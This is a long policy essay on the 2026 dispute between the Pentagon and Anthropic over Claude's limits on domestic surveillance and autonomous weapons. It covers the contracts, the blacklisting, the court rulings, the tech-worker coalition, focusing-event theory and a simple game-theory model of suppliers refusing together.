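# The Pentagon dispute over AI safeguards as a focusing event: AI companies, tech workers and the public interest

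## Focusing events and limits on military AI: the background

The Pentagon dispute over AI safeguards is a conflict between the US Department of Defense and the AI company Anthropic over who decides how the military may use a commercial AI model. In July 2025 the department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a briefing by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* dates the first tensions over permitted uses to the last quarter of 2025. The open conflict lasted from January to March 2026.

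Anthropic refused to let its model, Claude, be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Mass domestic surveillance means collecting or analysing data about people in the United States in bulk, without suspicion of each person. Fully autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack. On February 27, 2026, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to name Anthropic a supply chain risk. This designation is a formal finding that lets the government bar a supplier's products from its own systems and its contractors' work on security grounds. Anthropic challenged the orders in court on March 9.

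### The parties

The Pentagon, which since September 2025 has also called itself the Department of War, buys AI models and wants to use them for anything the law permits. Anthropic, led by chief executive Dario Amodei, sells Claude to the department for work including intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Its competitors OpenAI, Google and xAI hold similar contracts. The engineers and researchers at these companies build the models and can petition, speak out or resign. Public-interest groups are non-profits that campaign or litigate on issues such as civil liberties, digital rights and arms control, and they often oppose these companies. Congress writes the laws and controls the funding, and the federal courts decide whether the government may treat a supplier as it treated Anthropic.

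The two sides' stated positions were closer than the rupture suggests. On February 26 the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons, and wanted only to use AI for "all lawful purposes", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Amodei replied the same day that current AI systems are too unreliable to power autonomous weapons without endangering troops and civilians, and that surveillance law does not account for what AI tools can now do. He added that autonomous weapons may yet prove critical to national defence. Both sides thus disavowed the two uses for now, but they disagreed about whether a supplier could prohibit them in its terms of sale.

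### Focusing events and policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in 1984 for a push that makes officials look at a problem they have been able to ignore, such as a disaster, a symbol that catches on, or a policymaker's personal experience. Birkland (2018) argued that this was too broad. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Thomas Birkland coauthored, sets out the tighter definition he had proposed in 1997. A potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. It harms, or reveals possible harm to, a definable area or "community of interest", and policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time. Birkland wrote "potential" because nobody can know beforehand how much attention an event will draw.

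The condition about timing matters because officials who hear of a failure months before anyone else can settle it quietly or prepare their account of it. When everyone hears at once, groups outside government have a better chance to present their own account.

Birkland's *After Disaster* drew on earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and a quarrel over contract terms fits the definition of a focusing event only in part. The blacklisting was abrupt, and senior legislators seem to have learned of the clash much as the public did. Senator Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, was "deeply disturbed" by the reports, according to Axios' *Congress urged to probe Pentagon-Anthropic clash* (2026). But the company and the department had been arguing for months, and the harm was immediate only for Anthropic and remained hypothetical for anyone whom an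 AI system might one day watch or target. The imperfect fit is not decisive, though. DeLeo and colleagues concluded that the COVID-19 pandemic failed the classic definition but still had a profound effect on the agendas of Congress and the press. Other theories of policy change also count court rulings and political upheavals as shocks.

The effect of an event that gains attention depends on whether policy proposals and political support are ready. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) explains Kingdon's three largely independent "streams" in politics. The problem stream consists of conditions that people have come to think government should fix. In the policy stream, experts and advocates work out proposals, often years before anyone wants them. The politics stream consists of elections, party strength, interest-group pressure and the public mood. A policy window is a short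 period in which the three meet: officials recognise the problem, a workable proposal is available, and the politics favour action. A window can be opened by a crisis or by "policy entrepreneurs", people who invest effort in joining a proposal to a problem when the chance comes. Technology companies may also play this part. Khanal and colleagues, cited by Signé, call them "super policy entrepreneurs", able to promote a problem, offer themselves as its solution and pay for the lobbying, while putting corporate interests first. Anthropic's conduct in a dispute about limits on its own product should be read with that in mind.

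### Sudden grievances

Kingdon's scheme explains when officials act, but it is less useful for explaining why people outside government begin to organise. Most people who dislike a policy never act on it, and sociologists of protest have long emphasised the organisations, money and personal networks that turn discontent into action. The idea of a "suddenly imposed grievance" describes an exception, in which an abrupt wrong that people can trace to somebody's decision leads some people to organise for the first time. A man-made disaster is more likely to have this effect than an earthquake, because people believe that someone could have chosen differently and can still be made to do so.

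The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979 is the standard case. Cable, Walsh and Warland (1988), in *Differential Paths to Political Activism*, used surveys, newsletters and fieldwork to compare activists from four community groups that formed in response, and found two separate paths into protest. Koopmans and Duyvendak, in *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, compared protest after the Chernobyl disaster in Germany, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland to examine how far mobilisation depends on objective conditions and grievances, and how far on the way people construct the "problem". Groups also form more readily where an earlier movement has already established an argument and a habit of protest, as the environmental movement had done around nuclear power.

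The Pentagon's demand can be traced to specific people, as the theory requires, because named officials issued dated orders. But few of those who objected were directly affected, unlike the protesters who lived near the Three Mile Island reactor. Engineers at rival companies, for example, objected on principle or because they worried that their own employer would be next.

### Why attention is not yet a rule

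An issue can reach the agenda without leading to a law. Signé describes work by Herweg and colleagues that splits Kingdon's window in two. In the first, the "agenda window", a problem and a solution are joined in a proposal. In the second, the "decision window", vetoes, party discipline and vote counts determine whether the proposal is adopted, and many proposals fail at this stage.

DeLeo and colleagues give several reasons why. Concern tends to fade as people see the costs of a remedy, a pattern Anthony Downs called the issue-attention cycle in 1972. On bitterly contested subjects, each side uses the event to promote its own account of the problem, so school shootings in the United States can repeatedly dominate the agenda without much change in the law. A single event seldom opens a policy window by itself; experience of the same failure has to accumulate. Even a new law may only give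 existing programmes more money.

A 2024 study by Schiff, which Signé summarises, found that public attention to AI on social media influenced the agenda of Congress when people were discussing economic issues, but not when they were discussing ethics. Surveillance and autonomous killing are primarily ethical issues, so this suggests that a public outcry about them is less likely to influence Congress. However, the study concerned ordinary social media attention, and a clash between a president and a large company is a stronger signal.

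The stricter test of whether an episode like this one has changed anything is therefore whether it leaves a lasting limit that binds the government or every supplier and survives a change of contract, company or official. Headlines, open letters and even new contract language are poor measures of that. A statute can pass the test, but a promise by one secretary of defense or the conscience of one chief executive cannot. A letter to congressional committees, which Axios reported on February 26, contained the same complaint about leaving "a private company to be the last line of defense" for constitutional rights, and the statement "That is Congress's job".

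### How a company can limit a military customer

A supplier of AI models has a few means of restraining a customer, and each has a weakness.

The first limit is the supplier's usage policy, which sets out what customers may and may not do with its models. Anthropic's general policy prohibits using Claude to incite violence or to develop or design weapons. Such a policy binds customers because they accept it as a condition of access, but the supplier can make exceptions. Anthropic was reportedly willing to adapt its terms for the Pentagon, apart from the two red lines. The supplier can also rewrite the policy, and companies do revise voluntary commitments under pressure or for their own reasons. Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026) notes that on February 24, during the dispute, Anthropic loosened a separate safety policy, under which it had once pledged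 to stop training new models until it could guarantee safety guidelines in advance.

A contract can confirm, amend or override a supplier's usage policy, and the Pentagon sought to override it. A department memorandum of January 2026 gave officials 180 days to add an "any lawful use" term to AI contracts. It also told them to choose models whose suppliers' policies would not get in the way of lawful military work. The New American's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute Further Exposes Government Push for Autonomous Weapons and AI Surveillance* quotes the memorandum from a strongly partisan standpoint. Under an "any lawful use" term, the supplier's list of forbidden uses no longer applies, and the military may use the model for anything the law does not prohibit.

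Enforcing contract terms also requires someone to notice a breach. The press reported that the military had used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic reportedly asked about the Pentagon's use of its model, and the inquiry alarmed department officials, who feared that the company might try to restrict them.

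Technical safeguards are meant to prevent a breach before it happens. A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, or run a second program that screens the model's inputs and outputs. But the model may have no information about the purpose of a request. A thousand location records look much the same whether they come from an investigation under a warrant or from a dragnet, and a user can split a large surveillance task into small, innocent-looking ones. On a classified network, the supplier may also see little of what users do.

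A company's last resort is to withdraw, by declining to renew, update or support the model. This threat is stronger when the supplier is harder to replace. In February 2026 Claude was the only AI model on a number of the Pentagon's classified systems, which, as Opinio Juris observed, gave Anthropic some leverage and also exposed it to pressure. This dependence also gave the department a reason to bring in the other suppliers. If a company does withdraw, its limits no longer apply to the military's use of AI.

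Each of these instruments applies to only one company's product, and lasts only while that company keeps the contract and remains willing to insist on the limits.

### Directive 3000.09

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in November 2012, sets the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, the subject of one of the two red lines. The version in force when the dispute began dates from January 2023.

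As the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out, US policy prohibits neither the development nor the use of autonomous weapons, although news reports have often described the directive as a ban. The directive classifies weapons by the role of the human operator.

| Category | What the human does |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous ("in the loop") | Selects the individual targets or target groups that the weapon then engages |
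| Operator-supervised ("on the loop") | Monitors the weapon and can halt an engagement |
| Autonomous ("out of the loop") | Activates the weapon, which then selects and engages targets without further intervention |

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A 2018 US government paper described "appropriate" as a flexible term whose meaning can vary with the weapon, the kind of warfare and the operational context. A commander can satisfy the requirement by studying the situation and deciding to release a weapon that then finds its own targets.

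NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon official as saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The Congressional Research Service reads the directive differently, and the text supports its reading, because it defines a class of weapons that need no further human intervention and sets out a procedure for approving them.

Testing must show that a weapon works as expected against an adversary who adapts, and that it keeps to the time and area its operators intended. If it cannot, it must break off or seek further human input. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in cases of "urgent military need". Some systems are exempt from it, including operator-supervised defences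 that protect bases or crewed ships against sudden or massed attack, provided they select only materiel targets.

The directive also excludes cyberspace capabilities, mines and any system that is not a weapon. A language model that sifts intelligence and proposes targets for human approval seems to fall outside the directive, although it may influence the decision to strike. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software chain that leads to a strike as a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, sees the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means as a critical gap. The directive does not address domestic surveillance, the other red line.

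Most importantly, it is a policy, not a statute. It binds the department whichever company supplies the software, unlike a company's usage policy, but the department's own leaders can rewrite it. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that.

The rules Congress had put into law by the time of the rupture were reporting requirements. Congress used the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly statute that sets defence policy, to require notice of changes to the directive within 30 days, annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and notice of waivers. The waiver provision requires the secretary to explain a waiver to the defence committees within 30 days of issuing it, but gives them no power to refuse it. The provision also covers "any successor directive", so it would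 still apply if the directive were rewritten.

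## From the 2025 contracts to the March 2026 blacklisting

### Claude's entry into classified work

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in November 2024, through a partnership between Anthropic and Palantir, a data-analysis company with large government contracts. From March 2025 the Pentagon also used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers that can analyse documents marked Top Secret. These dates come from the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures against Anthropic. She set out the facts again in August, with more evidence, in the court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

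The two rulings give the fullest account of the dispute, but many of the facts that Lin treated as undisputed come from one side. For example, her description of the decisive meeting relies on a sworn statement by Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, which the government could have contradicted but did not. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering and the Pentagon's main negotiator, complained on X of "dozens of factual errors" in the March order. But in the declarations he filed in the case, he did not dispute Heck's statement that the negotiations had stayed cordial.

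Anthropic's terms for Claude Gov were looser than those for its commercial product. By January 2026 they permitted offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they had always contained the two red lines. Anthropic relied entirely on the contract for these limits. According to the Northern District of California, it had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the military used the model.

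Officials raised no objection to the terms at this stage. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed a two-year contract with the company, one of the four worth up to $200 million each. A month later the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for federal agencies, agreed to make Claude available to all three branches of government.

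In September 2025 a conflict over law enforcement surfaced between Anthropic and the Trump administration. The company's restrictions on surveillance were at odds with work at the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Relations were already poor because Anthropic had lobbied against a bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI. In October David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI, accused the company of using fear to win regulation that would favour it. This history makes it harder to treat the later Pentagon dispute as purely a disagreement about military needs.

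### The demand for "all lawful uses"

The Pentagon's own demand arose from a plan to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for giving staff access to commercial AI models. When talks began in the autumn of 2025, officials told Anthropic that it must remove every usage restriction and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Hegseth launched the platform in December with Google's Gemini, and models from OpenAI and xAI followed.

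Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two red lines. In emails to Michael, Amodei defended both limits, on surveillance and on weapons, mainly on grounds of reliability. A model searching for information about one group of people might collect far more about Americans than its user intended, and so accidentally break the law. On January 15, 2026, Amodei wrote that the proposals were based on an understanding of how the models behave and were not meant to second-guess the department's operations. But the company also told the court that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", so better test results alone might not have ended the dispute.

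The two sides disagree about what Anthropic asked for at a meeting on December 4. Michael said in a declaration that Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call the company "in real time" if it needed an exception to a red line. Elsewhere he called this a demand for an approval role in the chain of operational decisions. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the two limits, and the company had proposed contract language disclaiming such authority. Michael's complaint is still understandable, because if only the supplier can waive a rule, it has a say whenever an officer wants the rule waived, however rarely that happens.

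Hegseth turned the negotiating position into general policy on January 9, 2026, when he issued three coordinated memoranda on AI, data and innovation. He followed them with a speech on January 12, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The memorandum on AI strategy contained the "any lawful use" order, with a 180-day deadline that fell in early July. As quoted in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, it also gave the department's AI office 90 days to set benchmarks for "model objectivity" as a main criterion for buying AI, and required the office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memorandum.

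These instructions appeared in a section on "Responsible AI" with the subtitle "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Defense One (2026) explained that a use of AI would have to meet only the legal standard that the department applies to force in general. Hegseth also used the section to attack diversity programmes and "ideological 'tuning'" of models. He thus treated a supplier's limits on weapons and surveillance as part of the same problem as political bias in chatbots.

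The order covered every AI supplier. It also made a compromise harder, because an official who accepted Anthropic's two exceptions would have had to depart from the secretary's written instruction. Press reports in January and February connected the policy to Anthropic and quoted Hegseth as rejecting models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

By then, both sides were making their case in public. In January, Amodei published a long essay that called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democratic governments, and he discussed the subject with The New York Times on February 12. Michael told reporters that a company could not sell AI to the department and then stop the department from using it to do its work. In private, the two men complained to each other about the "noise" in the press.

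### The Venezuela operation

In February, the press reported that Anthropic had asked about the use of Claude in the capture of Nicolás Maduro. These reported questions became one of the Pentagon's main grievances. Michael later cited an incident of this kind as evidence that the company could not be trusted during "active military operations". Lin does not identify the operation in the rulings, but the description resembles the reports about Venezuela.

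The evidence for the grievance is thin. In his declaration, Michael attributed the questioning to an unnamed Anthropic executive who had spoken to a software vendor that supports the department's operations. He did not identify anything the company had done to stop the use. Lin could not tell from the government's record whether the executive had been concerned about the law, morality or Claude's ability to do the job. Before the blacklisting, Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to what its tools had done in that operation, and the government did not dispute this.

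### The ultimatum of February 24

Hegseth met Amodei and Heck at the end of February to discuss the two limits. In Heck's undisputed account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but added that other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold "any veto power" over the department. He did not describe Anthropic's models as unsafe or vulnerable to compromise.

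Hegseth then gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept "all lawful uses". If it did not, the department would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other federal agency. Alternatively, the department might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government require companies to fill orders needed for national defence. Hegseth would use it to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions.

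Amodei called the two threats contradictory because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated its product as indispensable. An official can consistently value a tool and distrust its maker, but it is harder to explain why anyone who feared sabotage by a company would consider forcing it to keep supplying the military. In August, the federal court for the Northern District of California also counted the threat to use the Defense Production Act as evidence that the later finding of a security risk was not sincere.

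### The last exchange of contract wording

Michael and Amodei continued to exchange draft language through that week. Michael said publicly that the department had offered to acknowledge in writing the laws and policies that already restricted domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic replied on February 26 that the latest text had made almost no progress, and that the supposed compromise came with legal wording that would let the department disregard the safeguards whenever it chose.

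The two sides disagreed over whether the contract should only acknowledge existing law or set stricter limits. A clause that acknowledges existing law adds no new limits, and officials can loosen it by rewriting a policy such as Directive 3000.09 or interpreting a statute more broadly. If surveillance law had not kept up with AI, as Amodei argued, a promise to obey it would still allow the uses that worried the company. In the Pentagon's view, a stricter clause would have let a supplier impose a limit that Congress had not.

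In a February 27 memo to his staff, which the press later obtained, Amodei wrote that by the end of the talks the department was prepared to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about analysing data acquired in bulk. The government can buy some such data, including location records, from commercial brokers. If he was right, the main remaining disagreement was over domestic surveillance, and the dispute over weapons was close to settled. But this is one negotiator's account, from an angry memo in which he also accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about their own agreement.

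Amodei announced the refusal in a public statement on February 26. He accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and said that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. But he wrote that the company "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

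### February 27

At 3:47 p.m., before the deadline expired, President Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, though he gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the transition.

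A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and of trying to seize a veto over military operations. He also wrote that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Later that day OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the department.

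These two posts turned a contract dispute into a public event. Newspapers had covered it for weeks, and it had already reached members of Congress, but until that afternoon it was a disagreement over terms between a customer and a supplier. Both sides accept that the Pentagon may choose another vendor, but the posts affected people who had taken no part in the negotiations. On Hegseth's wording, a company that ran its customer service chatbot on Claude could no longer be a defence contractor. The president's order would have prevented the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design a website.

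Officials and the public learned of the orders at the same time, which is part of the definition of a focusing event. Agencies began acting on the president's post that same Friday. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude, and State Department staff received instructions "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The next day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to use Claude, and on Monday the Treasury announced that it was ending all use of it. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic to ask what the measures meant for them.

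The turning point could also be placed a day earlier, at Amodei's statement, because publicity may well have caused the escalation. Lin found no discussion of a supply chain risk in the record until the disagreement had become public, and she noted that the punitive measures came the day after he spoke. But if the government had responded to the statement by ending the contract, the company would have lost a sale, which other companies and agencies could have ignored.

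### The designation and the lawsuits

The formal justification for the blacklisting came after its announcement. On March 2, Michael completed a four-page memorandum that Lin later described as "the entirety of the government's rationale". Michael wrote that Anthropic had gone from "a potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" to an unacceptable threat during the contract talks. He cited its insistence on terms stricter than the law, the alleged approval role, the questions about a military operation and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

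Michael also made the technical argument that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of a war. The company answered with evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once it is running on the department's systems. A deployed model does not change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to supply a new one, which the department and its cloud providers test before use. At a hearing on March 24, the government's lawyer said he knew of no way for Anthropic to modify its products without the department's consent. By August the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and its case depended on whether it could trust the company.

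Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received two letters about it on March 4. One cited a procurement law that lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military information systems. The other cited the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which has its own process for judicial review. According to the Northern District of California, the government had never before applied the supply chain risk label to an American company.

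Michael was still negotiating on the morning the letters arrived. He emailed Amodei what appears to be revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier, he had described Amodei's company as a hostile party. Lin found the two positions difficult to reconcile and concluded that the government had been pursuing a deal and a public punishment at the same time.

The federal courts disagree about what the government was reacting to. Lin found that the government acted because Anthropic had criticised it publicly. The judges in Washington who heard the challenge under the 2018 law started with the contract dispute. Their April order, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), described Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for the determination. The September opinion in the D.C.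 Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) also said the decision came after the company "refused to relax contractual prohibitions" on Claude's use. Michael's memorandum cites both the refusal and the publicity, which came so close together that the dates alone cannot show which mattered more.

On March 5 the department's chief information officer ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products from "all DoW systems and networks" within 180 days, by about September 1. The order also applied to contracts with defence companies. The department then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using it as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

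Anthropic filed two suits on March 9. One, in the Northern District of California, challenged the president's order, Hegseth's post and the first designation. The other went to the federal appeals court in Washington because, as Lawfare explained, challenges under the 2018 law go directly to that court and must be filed within 60 days of the notice. In both cases Anthropic argued that the government had punished it for protected speech and denied it a fair process.

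Anthropic told the California court that customers had delayed deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars and that it could lose billions in revenue in 2026. Those figures are its own estimates, but other companies also described disruption, and trade associations reported that members were unsure whether they could ship products containing code written by Claude. At the March 24 hearing, the government's lawyer conceded that Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic had "absolutely no legal effect at all". The lawyer answered "I don't know" when Lin asked why Hegseth had announced the ban.

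### The removal of Claude

On March 26, Lin suspended the measures before her, but her order did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude or prevent it from changing suppliers. The designation under the 2018 law also remained in force. The department therefore continued removing Claude while the lawsuits proceeded.

Removing Claude was difficult because other companies had built it into their products. For example, it was part of the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that the military uses to sort and analyse intelligence. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported on September 11 that officials were hurrying the migration and expected to have all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. By then the 180 days had already passed.

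Other parts of the government were meanwhile seeking Anthropic's help. In April the company announced Mythos, a new model that it offered first for defensive cybersecurity, and Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials. According to news reports cited by the Northern District of California, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, were starting to use the model. The government submitted no evidence explaining why it would work on such projects with a company it considered an intolerable security risk.

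On October 5 the BBC reported that the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon had missed its original end-of-August target because of the number of systems that contained Claude, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean report on the BBC's story. By then the department had expanded its work with Google, xAI and OpenAI.

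## The view that the demand created an alliance for safeguards

Supporters of this view hold that the Pentagon's demand led people who normally compete with AI companies, or campaign against them, to defend one company's safeguards. Employees of Google and OpenAI asked their employers to side with a competitor. Civil-liberties organisations went to court to support a company that sells AI to intelligence agencies. A public-interest group filed a brief for scientists at Google and OpenAI. Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding frontier AI labs’ guardrails from government overreach* (2026) describes the brief as "a show of tech industry solidarity".

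This causal claim is true only if these people acted together because of what the Pentagon did, and if they came to support specific limits as well as to dislike the government's methods.

### From a demand to an alliance

The process starts with a demand that people of different politics find egregious. The Pentagon asked for a general right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but disavowed the two uses that Anthropic wanted to exclude. The Google and OpenAI employees who signed the open letter "We Will Not Be Divided" described the same demand by its worst consequences, saying the department wanted permission to use their companies' models for domestic mass surveillance and for "autonomously killing people without human oversight".

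That description is one-sided, but there is an argument for it. Just Security's *Big Tech's Moment of Truth on AI Safety* points out that what counts as lawful depends on changing statutes, classified legal interpretations and the discretion of officials. A promise of lawful use would therefore look much like no limit to anyone outside the government. Some advocates of military AI were also uneasy. Jack Shanahan is a retired general who directed Project Maven, an earlier Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026), he wrote that no large language model "in its current form" should be considered for a fully lethal autonomous weapon.

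Research on suddenly imposed grievances suggests that people also need someone to blame. Hegseth had set the deadline and made the threats himself, so campaigners could address a person who had the power to reverse the decision. A coalition of workers' groups at Amazon, Google and Microsoft warned that if any company gave in, Hegseth "will have won the ability to surveil our communities", at home and abroad. HRD's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use* quotes the coalition's letter alongside two others that circulated at the same time.

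The two limits were simple enough for all these groups to support. People can agree with them without reading a contract, knowing how a language model works, or sharing each other's reasons. A privacy campaigner may object to the government buying data in bulk, an arms-control group to machines that kill, and an engineer to the error rate of current models. The same people would be much harder to rally around the review procedure in Directive 3000.09.

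The penalty then brought in people who had no particular position on surveillance or weapons. In *An open letter to the Department of War and Congress*, founders, engineers, investors and executives wrote that the government should not retaliate against a company for declining to change a contract. They feared that retaliation would lead every AI developer to conclude it must accept whatever terms the government set. The invitation to sign added that a signature would be "especially impactful" from someone at a leading lab other than Anthropic, presumably because support from a competitor is harder to dismiss as self-interest. The newsletter post *AI vs. the pentagon* grants that cancelling the $200 million contract would have been understandable, but cites the journalist Kelsey Piper's view that no constituency should endorse the supply chain penalty.

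On this view, the Pentagon's severity made the coalition broad, because investors would have had little reason to protest the end of a single contract.

### The dispute as a focusing event

Whether the dispute meets Birkland's criteria of suddenness, rarity, concentrated harm and simultaneous discovery depends partly on which event one has in mind.

The blacklisting was sudden, unprecedented and public, but the demand fits the idea of a focusing event less well because it had been building for months. Employees began signing before the blacklisting. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* reported that more than 200 had signed by the evening of February 26, so the earliest support was a response to a threat that people had read about in the press.

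The condition about harm is harder to satisfy. In DeLeo and colleagues' examples of events that changed policy, the damage had already happened. The Exxon Valdez oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, and the attacks of September 11, 2001 changed aviation security worldwide. The campaigners in the Pentagon dispute were warning about surveillance and killing that might follow if Anthropic gave way. Birkland's definition includes potential harm, so the dispute can still count as a focusing event, but it is a weaker example because the harm was not visible in the way an oil slick is. Campaigners had to argue that the software might be misused, and the government denied that it intended any misuse.

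Some of the surveillance harm was less hypothetical. In March, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, noted that Customs and Border Protection had already bought data on Americans from the online advertising industry, and that Immigration and Customs Enforcement used a tool that maps millions of people's devices from purchased phone data. These examples show that data that could be used for mass surveillance was on sale and that agencies were buying it, though neither agency belongs to the Pentagon and EFF did not say that either used Claude for this.

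The harm was also unevenly concentrated. The penalty fell on one company and threatened a handful of others, which are rich, well organised and used to lobbying. The harm from mass surveillance would be spread thinly across the population, and the people most exposed to autonomous weapons are soldiers and foreigners. The dispute therefore fits Birkland's definition better as an event about punishing suppliers than as one about surveillance or weapons. On that reading, the blacklisting should draw a loud reaction and the safeguards should have a weaker constituency, which fits poorly with the alliance view.

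DeLeo and colleagues add that an event is more influential when officials can claim that nobody could have foreseen it, because they can then blame the failure on chance. Officials could not do that here, because Hegseth's orders were deliberate. A deliberate act is easier to protest against, but legislators from the president's party could respond to this one only by rebuking their own administration.

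Birkland came to doubt his original theory that focusing events lead people to learn about the "real" problems behind them, and called it "rather mechanistic". Congress could learn from this episode that procurement law gives the defense secretary too much power over suppliers, and limit that power without addressing surveillance or autonomous weapons.

### The theory behind the employees' letter

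The letter "We Will Not Be Divided" said the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies by making each one afraid that its rival would yield. The signatories argued that this could succeed only while the companies were unsure of one another's positions, and they intended the letter to remove that uncertainty.

A small example shows when this theory is right. Suppose there are only two AI companies, and each must accept or refuse the Pentagon's terms without knowing what the other will do. Each outcome is given a number for how good it is for a company, taking money, reputation and principle together. The numbers are illustrative and not based on estimates of real contracts.

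| The company's choice | Its result if the other refuses | Its result if the other accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 4 | −3 |
| Accept | 3 | 1 |

If both refuse, the Pentagon has no substitute and must bargain, so each company gets 4. If both accept, they share the work on the Pentagon's terms and get 1 each. A company that refuses alone loses the business, suffers the penalty and gets −3, while its rival takes the contract and gets 3.

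Suppose one company thinks the other will refuse with probability *p*. Refusing then gives it an average of 4*p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 7*p* − 3. Accepting gives it 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1. Refusing is at least as good as accepting only if 7*p* − 3 ≥ 2*p* + 1, or *p* ≥ 0.8.

That is a lot of confidence to have in a competitor. A company that thinks its rival is as likely to refuse as to accept expects 0.5 from refusing and 2 from accepting, so it accepts, even though both would do better by refusing together. Once both refuse, though, neither can gain by switching alone. The signatories were right in this situation that assurance would help. If each company became sure that the other would refuse, both payoffs could rise from 1 to 4 with no change in the contract or the threat.

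With a harsher penalty for refusing alone, a company must be more confident that its rival will also refuse. If refusing alone brings −8 instead of −3, the condition becomes 12*p* − 8 ≥ 2*p* + 1, and *p* must be at least 0.9. Joint refusal remains stable however large the penalty is, because a company that is certain its rival will refuse does not expect to incur it.

A larger reward for accepting can make mutual refusal unstable. If the company that accepts alone gets 5 and the penalty returns to −3, accepting is worth 4*p* + 1, which exceeds the 7*p* − 3 from refusing at every possible value of *p*. Even a company that knows its rival will refuse does better by accepting, because it gets 5 instead of 4. Shared knowledge therefore can't make mutual refusal stable again, since a company that learns its rival is refusing also learns that the whole contract is available.

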